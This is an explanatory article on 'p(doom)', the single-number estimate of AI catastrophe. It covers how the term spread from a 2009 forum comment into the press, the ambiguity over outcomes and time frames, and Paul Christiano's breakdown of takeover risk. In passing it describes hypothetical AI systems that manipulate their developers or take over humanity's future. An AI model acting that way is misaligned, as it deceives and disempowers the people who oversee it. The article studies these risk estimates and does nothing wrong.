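# P(doom): how a one-number estimate of AI catastrophe became public shorthand, and the arguments for and against using it

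## What a p(doom) figure is meant to state

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. People give the figure in interviews, on podcasts and on social media, usually as a percentage and often without saying what would count as doom or by when it would have to happen. The term goes back to a 2009 comment on an internet forum. In October 2026, the economics writer Tim Harford called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

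In February 2026, Liron Shapira asked Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, for his p(doom) in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, an episode of the interview show Doom Debates. Shapira wanted a wild guess and allowed for an error of a factor of ten. Bonnell asked whether doom meant the destruction of the entire planet, what period the estimate covered, and whether it counted only AI as a cause. Shapira replied that doom was "a variable definition", roughly the permanent end of humanity's future, and let Bonnell choose the other terms. Bonnell then put human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years at less than 1 percent. He put a disaster that left under a tenth of humanity alive at probably less than 5 percent. Almost an hour later, Shapira asked for the probability of AI doom in the next twenty years, and Bonnell said "I'll up it to five percent".

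That was partly a change of mind, but the question had also changed. It now covered only AI instead of any cause, and twenty years instead of a hundred, both of which should lower the figure. The outcome had broadened from zero living humans to Shapira's "doom", which could raise it. Anyone who records only "Destiny, 5 percent" loses this information.

### Probability for an event that happens once

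A life insurer can base a probability on a long record of cases. On one old view, probability simply is frequency, the number of times an outcome occurred divided by the number of trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a problem for this view. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whether or not the coin is fair. Elections and wars also happen once each, yet people find it natural to say that a candidate had a 60 percent chance. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in an endless series of trials, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. An AI catastrophe that ended human history would also be a single case, since it could happen only once.

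So a p(doom) can only be a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Such a number can be reasonable even when the feared event was never possible. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk to the whole species at the time, because people have to decide based on what they know, and what they knew then left some probability of disaster.

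Philosophers have long tried to define subjective probabilities through betting. On this account, a person's probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3 if 30 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The account fits extinction badly, since nobody would be around to collect. Bostrom remarks, "Only a fool would bet on human extinction", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that a man in Britain did so during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

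Another way to fix the bet is to reverse it, so that the pessimist gets money now and pays it back later if the world is still there. Bonnell asked Shapira whether anyone had tried this. Setting fair terms requires calculating a choice's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10.

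Shapira said that at a p(doom) of 99 percent he would gladly take a million dollars now and owe ten million later. He would expect to repay only one time in a hundred, so the expected repayment would be $100,000. At his actual figure of about 50 percent over twenty-five years, the expected repayment rises to $5 million, and he is saving for retirement instead. Leaving interest aside, a one-dollar loan breaks even at a repayment of 1/(1 − p) dollars, where p is the probability of doom before the debt falls due. That is $100 at 99 percent and $2 at 50 percent. At 5 percent it is about $1.05, and a few years of ordinary interest would far exceed the extra five cents. Such bets might expose someone who professes near-certainty without meaning it, but they can hardly distinguish a sincere 5 percent from a sincere 1 percent.

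Most forecasts can also be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance will happen. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, made pundits' vague forecasts testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is about the death of all humans. Critics and defenders of p(doom) dispute whether a number that can't be tested this way means anything.

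A weaker test is whether a p(doom) figure is consistent with the speaker's other probabilities. On the most permissive theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, rationality requires only that a person's probabilities fit together and that the person follow a rule for revising them when new evidence comes in. Under this theory, a p(doom) of 0.01 percent and one of 99 percent could both be rational, provided that each speaker's other beliefs were consistent with the figure.

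### Which catastrophe

The plainest meaning of "doom" is human extinction, but much of the discussion uses the wider idea of existential catastrophe. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is such an outcome. People may survive the second kind. Bostrom's catalogue includes "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into anything much greater, as well as "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. A later definition, in *Existential Risk*, refers to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" development, so two people who foresee the same future can disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

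A third outcome people have in mind is disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it alongside extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Grey and Segerie call a disaster that strikes around a tenth of the world's population catastrophic, but existential only if humanity can never recover its full potential. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was recoverable. Bonnell's second scenario, in which nine in ten people die, might be too, if the survivors managed to rebuild.

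The consistency test rules out giving extinction a 10 percent chance and existential catastrophe 5 percent, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Suppose someone used those figures to price tickets that each pay a dollar if the event happens. An opponent could sell that person the extinction ticket for 10 cents, buy the catastrophe ticket for 5, and keep the difference. If extinction came, the two payouts would cancel. If some other existential catastrophe came, the opponent would also collect a dollar. But if one person says 5 percent and means extinction, while another says 10 percent and means any existential catastrophe, they may agree about everything.

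Interviewers seldom specify what they mean by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use the word for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. On stage in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term" but answered anyway. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". These figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for a mediocre outcome. Amodei probably did not mean to rule one out and was speaking loosely.

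### On what assumption, and by when

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another happens. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of mental work, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if someone does. Out of a hundred possible futures, she would expect fifty to contain superintelligence and ten of those fifty to end in catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if superintelligence is built, and her overall probability of a catastrophe that follows superintelligence is 10 percent. She could give the first figure on one podcast and the second on another without having changed her view.

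The sum is correct only if AI cannot cause a catastrophe without superintelligence. If she also gave a 2 percent chance to a catastrophe in the other fifty futures, for example because a weaker system could help someone make a biological weapon, that would add one future in a hundred and bring the total to 11 percent.

People with opposite views can have the same p(doom). Someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming and thinks it 90 percent likely to go well has a p(doom) of 10 percent. So does someone who gives superintelligence only a 10 percent chance of being built but is certain that it would be fatal. Presumably the first would want to know how to make superintelligence safer, while the second would want to know whether anyone is close to building it.

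A p(doom) figure depends just as much on the period it covers. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance in each decade that humanity reaches has a figure of about 65 percent for the century, because the chance of getting through all ten decades is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The figure also depends on whether the person assumes governments and companies will react to the danger, which often goes unstated. Someone who expects them to step in will give a lower number than someone who imagines development continuing without interference.

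Even careful surveys leave the meaning of a p(doom) figure partly open. In one of several versions of a 2023 survey question, researchers asked AI scientists for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...", without setting a deadline or separating the two outcomes. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, a gap that arises when a minority gives very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 percent on an adapted version before the event began. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, partly to more than two years of AI progress, and partly to the wording, because the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded".

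### Who gives the figures, and how far apart they are

Four groups often come up in discussions of p(doom). Rationalists are a community centered on the internet forum LessWrong who habitually state their beliefs as probabilities. Effective altruists, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical piece in Scientific American, aim to use resources to benefit human lives as much as possible and have increasingly turned to AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Accelerationists, who often call themselves "e/acc", want AI developed as fast as possible and reject the warnings of extinction. Frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose systems, and several of their leaders and researchers have given their own p(doom).

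The published figures cover nearly the whole scale. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01 percent and called it less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99 percent, though Axios gives no deadline for his figure. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). A month later Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, put the risk at 50 percent if someone creates artificial superintelligence.

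Irving's figure assumes that superintelligence arrives. Hubinger's does not, and it specifies an outcome and a ten-year limit. Public lists print such answers in a single column, where Irving looks about five times as worried as Hubinger. Suppose both figures refer to the death of all humans, and someone gives superintelligence a 25 percent chance of arriving within the decade and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone before the decade ends. That person could agree with both statements, because their overall estimate for the decade would be 12.5 percent.

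## How the term spread from a 2009 forum comment to the general press

The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that a programmer named Tim Tyler left on a LessWrong post called "This Failing Earth" on 25 May 2009. Tyler found the post gloomy and thought humanity's position "pretty sweet". People had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and had always been wrong, so he wondered "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated".

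Tyler thought some people announce that the end is near because they want to be heroes who save the world. He also thought such predictions attract attention. The astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*, and people had listened. "Doom sells," Tyler wrote. Another user objected that the world's survival so far is not evidence, presumably because nobody would be left to notice if it had ended. Tyler replied that he was pointing to how long the world had survived, which was some evidence.

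Tyler's doom could come from any cause, but in 2010 he tied the term to AI in an attack on the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anyone interested in "p(DOOM)", he wrote, would do better not to consult an organization that "wants your dollars to help them SAVE THE WORLD". He argued that the institute had a reason to exaggerate because its donors gave money in the belief that the world was at risk. He added that the people most convinced of a high p(DOOM) would also be the most likely to get involved.

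A defender of the institute replied that its staff could earn five times as much elsewhere, and that it warned only of some chance of disaster over the next hundred years. The point about salaries is a fair answer to the charge of greed, but it doesn't address the point about who gets involved, which holds even if everyone at the institute is sincere. Readers voted Tyler's comment down to a score of minus four.

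### The gap between 2010 and 2021

The next known use came eleven years later. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) is the log of an online chat on 6 November 2021 between Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. They discussed a scenario in which an AI system, trained on video games, text and puzzles, begins to manipulate the people around it. Shah could see how this would lead to an existential catastrophe if the early warning sign did not worry the programmers. He called that condition "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that a change of mind about it might also change the conclusion, though it did not feel to him like the main issue.

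Shah did not explain the term and Yudkowsky did not ask what it meant, so both had probably come across it before. Shah used it without Tyler's sarcasm. He treated p(doom) as a quantity that an argument might raise or lower, and he could discuss it without giving a number.

Nobody has documented whether or how the term passed from Tyler to Shah. A LessWrong user who searched for uses in between found none and guessed that Tyler and Shah came up with it independently. That is plausible, since P( ) is standard notation for probability and "doom" was already a common word in these arguments. But people may also have kept using the term in conversation, which would leave no written record.

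People were saying "p(doom)" aloud by early 2022, if a commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a later LessWrong post, remembers correctly. The commenter recalls people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking each other for their p(doom), "annoyingly and unproductively", before Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity" in April of that year. He argued that humanity would probably not survive and that people should work to improve the odds anyway. Others have suggested that the p(doom) habit grew out of the essay, but if the commenter is right, the habit already existed and the essay could at most have spread it.

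The post's author had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the term and was surprised to learn that he disliked it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines" (predictions of when AI will reach some level of ability) at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, "people invented 'p(doom)' to trade around instead". He thought p(doom) filled the same psychological role as timelines.

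### The press picks it up in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. At the end of the month the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported in *AI #14* that CNN and The New York Times had focused on extinction. He also wrote that "no one laughed" this time when a reporter raised the question at the White House.

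The statement gave no probability, so a journalist who wanted to know how worried the signatories were had to ask them. AI researchers already had a question for this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2023 essay *p(doom)* describes a workshop in the Bay Area where the icebreaker was "say your name and give p(doom)". Marcus could not find out where the term came from. One researcher told him it was a "fieldwide in-joke", shorthand for ideas that needed much longer treatment. Marcus worried more about what he called p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1 percent or more of the population, but that term never caught on.

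The essay also shows that some people in the field treated their estimates as tentative. Marcus quotes a talk by Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers. Grace said she had put the overall probability of doom at 19 percent that morning, when she could think more clearly because she wasn't on a stage. She advised the audience not to take much notice of the figure, since she might change it the next day.

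In July ABC News in Australia ran an article with a headline that began "It started as a dark in-joke". Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told the broadcaster he estimated a probability of around 20 percent that AI "turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product of those two is more than 25 percent, so Bengio must have included other factors that lowered his estimate. Most later lists and articles repeat only the 20 percent figure.

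"Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", published in The New York Times on 6 December 2023, did more than any other article to make the term known. In it, Kevin Roose traced the term to LessWrong, where Tyler apparently used it first. According to a summary by Valuetainment, an online media company, Roose described how an inside joke among AI researchers had entered everyday conversation during that year's AI boom, when ChatGPT passed the bar exam and image generators won art competitions. He also reported that people gave a figure partly to show they had thought seriously about the risk.

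Other outlets published their own versions within a day, and several treated the probability as something like a test result. The headline of Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023) included the phrase "how to calculate your score". Contxto's *Silicon Valley's New Metric*, on a site that covers Latin American startups, called p(doom) "a statistic", although it wasn't based on counted data. In Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), a joking piece, the writer explained that p(doom) was a score out of 100 and that 5 would be low, then gave a personal figure of "maybe 0.05". On that scale the figure means 0.05 percent, but as an ordinary probability between 0 and 1 it means 5 percent, a hundred times as much. The writer probably didn't care which, but anyone adding the answer to a list of estimates would have to guess.

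### Asking becomes a format

The term reached The New Yorker in March 2024 in *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), which describes dinner parties that Katja Grace held for people who feared an AI catastrophe or were curious about those who did. Guests at gatherings like these opened conversations with "What are your timelines?" or "What's your p(doom)?", the two questions Yudkowsky considered bad habits. Nicole Levin's *The doom scale* gives a first-hand account of a house party at a San Francisco mansion where ten tech workers lived together. Someone asked for Levin's p(doom) shortly after the conversation began. Levin had worked at an AI startup in Silicon Valley for almost a year and had heard the question many times.

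Outside these circles, interest was already fading. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes a period when asking for someone's p(doom) became "almost common", even outside Silicon Valley. Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, put hers at 15 percent. After that, according to the article, "the panic settled". The shock of ChatGPT wore off, chatbots in 2024 told people to put glue on pizza, and AI executives began to describe Chinese AI as a greater threat than rogue AI.

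People kept asking the question after the panic faded, partly because interviewers had made it a regular feature. Liron Shapira, who put it to Steven Bonnell, uses "What's Your P(Doom)" as both a recurring segment and the tagline of Doom Debates. He estimates that it may yield only about one bit of information, enough to tell whether a guest is somewhere between 10 and 90 percent or far outside that range. He thinks this is worth knowing because more than a third of his guests either give a figure he considers extreme, such as 0.1 percent, or start to argue about what a probability is.

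Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose figure was above 90 percent, and the policy writer Dean Ball, whose figure was below 0.1 percent. Shapira thought the debate became much clearer once they had stated their figures. As far as he could tell, their policies followed from those figures. But someone who dislikes AI regulation for other reasons may also be inclined to settle on a low figure, and a listener can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the figure or the policy came first.

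Some people now use their figure as the title of a piece explaining their whole position. After a debate with Shapira, Liam Robins (2025) set out his assumptions about AI risk at length in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. The two decimal places suggest far more precision than Robins claimed, as he wrote that he was not confident he had the right answer and wanted to lay out his reasoning so that others could challenge it. This is probably the best use of the format, because the number draws readers to an argument they can dispute.

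Hosts of much larger shows have also asked the question. When Lex Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, in June 2025, the published transcript had a chapter named after p(doom). Fridman put his own at about 10 percent. Pichai did not give a figure. He thought the underlying risk was fairly high but was optimistic because he expected people to pull together as the danger grew. His answer is hard to list alongside numerical estimates, but it includes a causal claim that a percentage would have left out.

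By then people were collecting the answers. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, publishes a list of them from highest to lowest, with familiar dangers included for comparison. The list correctly places one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a risk of about 17 percent with one bullet in six chambers, between the estimates of Dario Amodei and Lina Khan. A year of weekly BASE jumping is further down, and the yearly risk of a shark attack is below Yann LeCun's estimate.

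These comparisons make 15 percent easier to grasp, but they cover different periods of time. A trigger pull takes a second, while the figures for BASE jumping and sharks are risks per year. If someone's 15 percent covers the next fifty years and the danger is the same every year, the risk is about 0.3 percent a year, and a year of BASE jumping would be the fairer comparison. PauseAI ends the list with an appeal to join the group, "however high your p(doom) is".

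The table in Wikipedia's article on the term is longer and has no appeal at the end. In late 2026 it listed 39 people, including Roose and another technology journalist, Casey Newton. Most entries have a date and some have a note on what the figure covers, so the table is more careful than most lists. But each person needs a figure, so Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both appear at ">0%", which means only that they don't think a catastrophe is impossible. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, appears at about 5 to 50 percent with a date in May 2025, but he gave that answer on LessWrong in May 2011. The later date is when an editor looked up the page, so an opinion from before the current generation of AI looks recent.

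The term has also spread to settings where nobody is asking for a number. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. By the time Megan Crouse (2025) explained the phrase to readers of the trade publication eWeek, in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, its use as a dark joke was already in the past. "The economics of p(doom)", by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, appeared in the journal Economic Modelling in 2026.

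### Why it caught on

P(doom) must have spread partly because it is short. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggested that any replacement would first have to fit into tweets and "shouted conversations in bay area house parties". Yudkowsky's preferred question is too long for that. It asks people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Other commenters immediately asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant bringing the probability down to 10 percent or to zero. P(doom) is at least as vague, but it doesn't sound vague, so people answer before they find out that they mean different things.

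A request for someone's P(doom) is also hard to refuse. People asked for their views on AI risk can talk at length without committing to anything, but declining to give a percentage can look evasive. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has complained publicly that he generally hates being asked. Even Amodei, who dislikes the term, gave Axios a figure, and Axios put it in the headline, where it was much stronger than a vague warning would have been.

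The percentages can also be sorted, as PauseAI does, and Business Insider joked about this when it said that a high score makes you a doomer. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post from January 2024, Isaac King objected that people had begun to use a high figure as a sign of belonging or a way to start a conversation. The term's mathematical look probably helps it spread too, even when it irritates people. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, an article in The Spectator, calls the question a "pseudo-scientific manner" of expressing a belief but still opens with it.

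Another commenter on the Yudkowsky post thought the question spread through anxiety, which people pass on by asking each other for a number. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would explain why the question spread fastest in 2023, when many people were frightened for the first time, but so would the heavy press coverage that year.

Mowshowitz has defended the term because it is catchy. At LessOnline, a gathering of the rationalist community, he argued with a critic who later described the exchange on LessWrong. Mowshowitz accepted that p(doom) was vague and unsophisticated, but said that most people ignore the risk of extinction by default and that a phrase that gets them to consider it at all is useful. Tyler had noticed the same effect in 2009, when Rees's 0.5 got people's attention, but saw it as a reason for distrust.

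The critic agreed that the phrase has led some otherwise oblivious people to think about AI disasters, but he denied that the only alternative to p(doom) was silence. Other shorthand has spread, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario that narrates how advanced AI might arrive and go wrong, and a much-shared graph from the research group METR that plots the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Both give people something definite to argue about. Mowshowitz also asked whether prediction markets on elections were bad, since they too reduce a complicated matter to one probability. The critic answered that "P(Trump)" isn't a phrase people pass around and misunderstand. A market also has to specify what counts as a win and by when.

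Public attention since 2023 gives some support to both of them. In September 2026, figures of 10 and 20 percent reached people who had never heard of LessWrong. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "esoteric debate" becoming a "gut-level question" for millions. Numbers can clearly get people to listen. But the public lost interest in 2024, when the phrase was just as catchy, so it can't hold attention without events to sustain it. The critic's weak point is that he has no replacement, as he admitted. The best he could offer was a question like "Where do you stand on existential risks from AI?", which a politician could answer at length without taking a clear position.

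## Paul Christiano's figures of 2023 and the loss of detail in a single number

Paul Christiano gave a figure for doom on the Bankless podcast episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, released on 24 April 2023. He had run the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, and by then he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Before the end of the month, he published a list of probabilities on LessWrong that split the subject into parts, so readers can compare his short answer with his long one. He explained that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and that the question had many versions with different answers.

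### The full list

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. This combined a 15 percent chance that systems built by humans take over with a 7 percent chance that those systems do not take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover comes later.

Christiano estimated a 20 percent probability that more than half of humans would die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. An AI takeover accounted for 11 of those percentage points. The other 9 covered deaths without a takeover, for example in wars or terrorist attacks that AI had made more destructive.

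His broadest figure was a 46 percent chance that within the same ten years humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future". This combined 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without a takeover, and 15 for ruining the future in some other way during rapid technological change. He suggested that people might drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia, or make unwise commitments. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a page on a forum for effective altruists, reproduces the list alongside charts that readers made of it.

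The totals overlap, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count some futures two or three times. A takeover that kills most people belongs under all of them. Sorting the points into outcomes that exclude each other gives this:

| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability | In the 22% (takeover)? | In the 20% (most humans die)? | In the 46% (future ruined)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
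| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| No takeover, most humans survive, but the future is ruined in some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

The table counts every takeover as happening within the ten years. This is nearly right, because Christiano told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability fell within that period.

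Outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives account for 26 of the 46 percentage points. Only 22 of the 46 involve a takeover, the danger that alignment research mainly tries to prevent. Someone who read the 46 percent as the chance of an AI takeover might fund only alignment research, although Christiano thought slightly more than half of the danger lay elsewhere. One reader was surprised that he rated the risk of people "going crazy" almost as high as the risk of takeover, and suggested that working on it might be a great opportunity because so few people did.

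When Christiano added up the 46 percent, he relabeled the 9 points for "most humans die" as extinction, and when a reader noticed, he agreed that this was imprecise. Another reader objected that a future can be terrible for a very long time without being ruined for good. An immortal dictator, for example, might rule for a thousand years and then fall. Christiano's list has no entry for such a future, so it would fall in the last row of the table, where most people would expect to find the good futures.

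The figures also assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. When asked about a world in which nobody tried, Christiano raised his estimate for takeover by human-built systems from 15 percent to about 50. He thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90 percent if nobody ever tried and nothing else went wrong first, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. He asked readers to treat all his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might answer the same question with 33, 50 or 66 percent on different days, usually without having learned anything new.

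### Two headlines on the same day

News outlets picked up the podcast on 3 May 2023, when the list was already public. Cuthbertson (2023) reported in The Independent, under the headline *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI leading to "the destruction of humanity", and a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI reaches human cognitive ability. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), used a different figure, the chance that AI takes over and leaves many or most humans dead.

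Both figures came from the same interview, and Bove quoted them side by side in the body of the article. Cuthbertson left the lower one out. Anyone who saw only the two headlines would have thought one of them was wrong.

The 50 percent figure in The Independent is close to the 46 percent on Christiano's list for the chance of an irreversibly ruined future. He put the chance of most people dying at 20 percent, so a reader who took "destruction" to mean death would have come away with a number two and a half times too high.

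Fortune's figure seems closest to the 11 percent for a takeover that kills most people, but the upper end of its range is also near the 22 percent for takeovers of every kind. Christiano's quoted words don't settle which he meant, because the word "with", which joins the takeover to the deaths, is in square brackets, so Fortune must have supplied it. The headline also left out Christiano's fears of mass death without a takeover and of a ruined future in which most people survive.

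Neither outlet invented a number, and Christiano had used the word "doom" himself. Bankless had also described the subject more narrowly than he did in his answer, listing a segment of about two minutes as "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI".

People who followed the subject closely misread him too. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a blog essay from March 2023, listed Christiano at 10 to 20 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 90. After Christiano's longer list appeared, a reader who put the probability of a ruined future at 80 to 90 percent wrote that their views were closer to his than expected, because they had thought his number was nearer to 20 than to 50. This reader had probably been comparing a broad figure with one of Christiano's narrow ones. Another LessWrong user published a similar breakdown after people misinterpreted a few numbers the user had given on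 a podcast. It gave 24 percent for takeover, 31 percent for doom and 33 percent for outcomes that fit none of the categories.

### One term, many questions

Isaac King made the general case in his January 2024 post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which listed several things the term might mean. It could be the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It could also be the probability that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people, everyone dies shortly afterward, or the same probability for superintelligence. King thought there were about ten more readings. Lex Fridman apparently meant the chance that AI kills humanity at any time in the indefinite future, and some people included nuclear war and climate change.

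King's more important point is that people who disagree about p(doom) may be disagreeing about different things. He named three: whether large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can ever become AGI; whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence; and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Which of these matters most depends on how the question is interpreted. If it covers only the next ten years, the answer depends heavily on whether language models can become AGI. If it assumes AGI, that issue matters much less, and how quickly superintelligence would follow becomes important. If it assumes superintelligence, most of the remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment would be.

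Someone who thinks that language models are a dead end but that real AGI would be hard to align could give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. An opponent who heard only the low figure might spend an hour explaining to them that alignment is hard, which they already believe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* tentatively suggested Gary Marcus as an example of someone with this view.

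The ambiguity probably did less harm when fewer people used the term. In what the same discussion calls the "classic" scenario, an AI system improves very rapidly and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, so the chance of doom within a few years of AGI is almost the same as the chance of doom at any time. Many early users of the term also assumed that an AI whose goals did not match humanity's would almost certainly kill everyone, which makes takeover and extinction nearly the same event. Someone who accepts both assumptions can answer most versions of the question with one number. Christiano could not, because he expected many people to survive a takeover and saw other ways for the future to go wrong.

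Vladimir Nesov illustrated the resulting confusion with a hypothetical conversation in a comment on King's post. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning that humanity will very likely lose control of its future, though she isn't particularly worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob, who uses p(doom) to mean only extinction, is baffled and asks why AI would kill everyone. He says his own p(doom) is 5 percent and that building AI is worth the risk. Bob also puts the chance of humanity losing control at 95 percent, but Alice goes away believing he considers it unlikely.

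Alice and Bob do disagree about values, but their numbers don't show it. Bob considers losing control acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI, and Alice presumably doesn't. Evidence about AI systems would not settle that disagreement. In a comment on King's post, Christiano advised people to name the concrete outcome, such as extinction or takeover. He thought that even "existential risk", which has a published definition, would usually confuse a wider audience.

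The critic who argued with Mowshowitz at LessOnline made a similar complaint in a 2026 LessWrong post, which also called p(doom) fatalistic. He had met people who thought AI would probably cause a catastrophe but was unlikely to kill everyone. In his paraphrase, they reason that 99.999 percent of humanity might die, but that an AI would keep a few thousand people for science or for trade with aliens, so their p(doom) is about zero. With today's population of a little over eight billion, that percentage would leave about 80,000 people alive. Most listeners would call this doom, so they would misunderstand an answer of "about zero".

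He found as much confusion about the time frame. Some people he spoke to assumed a limit of five or ten years and excluded a slow loss of human control because it would take too long. Others meant "this century", which could mean the next 74 years or the next hundred. He had made bets and used prediction markets almost daily for years, and in his experience the hardest part of a bet was often agreeing on the exact terms.

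### Whether a definition is enough

The obvious solution is for people to say which outcome their number refers to. A commenter on the critic's post suggested the wording "the chance that all of us die within a generation after ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The speaker can then add that other bad outcomes are also likely. The commenter pointed out that real conversations rarely force anyone to give a bare number.

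Some people already do this. In a June 2023 comment on the forum thread *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Matthew Barnett put his p(doom) in the single digits if doom meant that AI suddenly takes over the world and quickly kills everyone. His figure was higher if doom meant extinction or disempowerment from any cause. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts almost certain extinction, gives a p(doom) of 2.6 percent and defines it as the odds that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It treats the chance that people use AI to bring about such an outcome as separate.

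A one-sentence definition still leaves some ambiguity. The 2.6 percent figure combines death with disempowerment, which Alice and Bob might not do, and the definition has no deadline.

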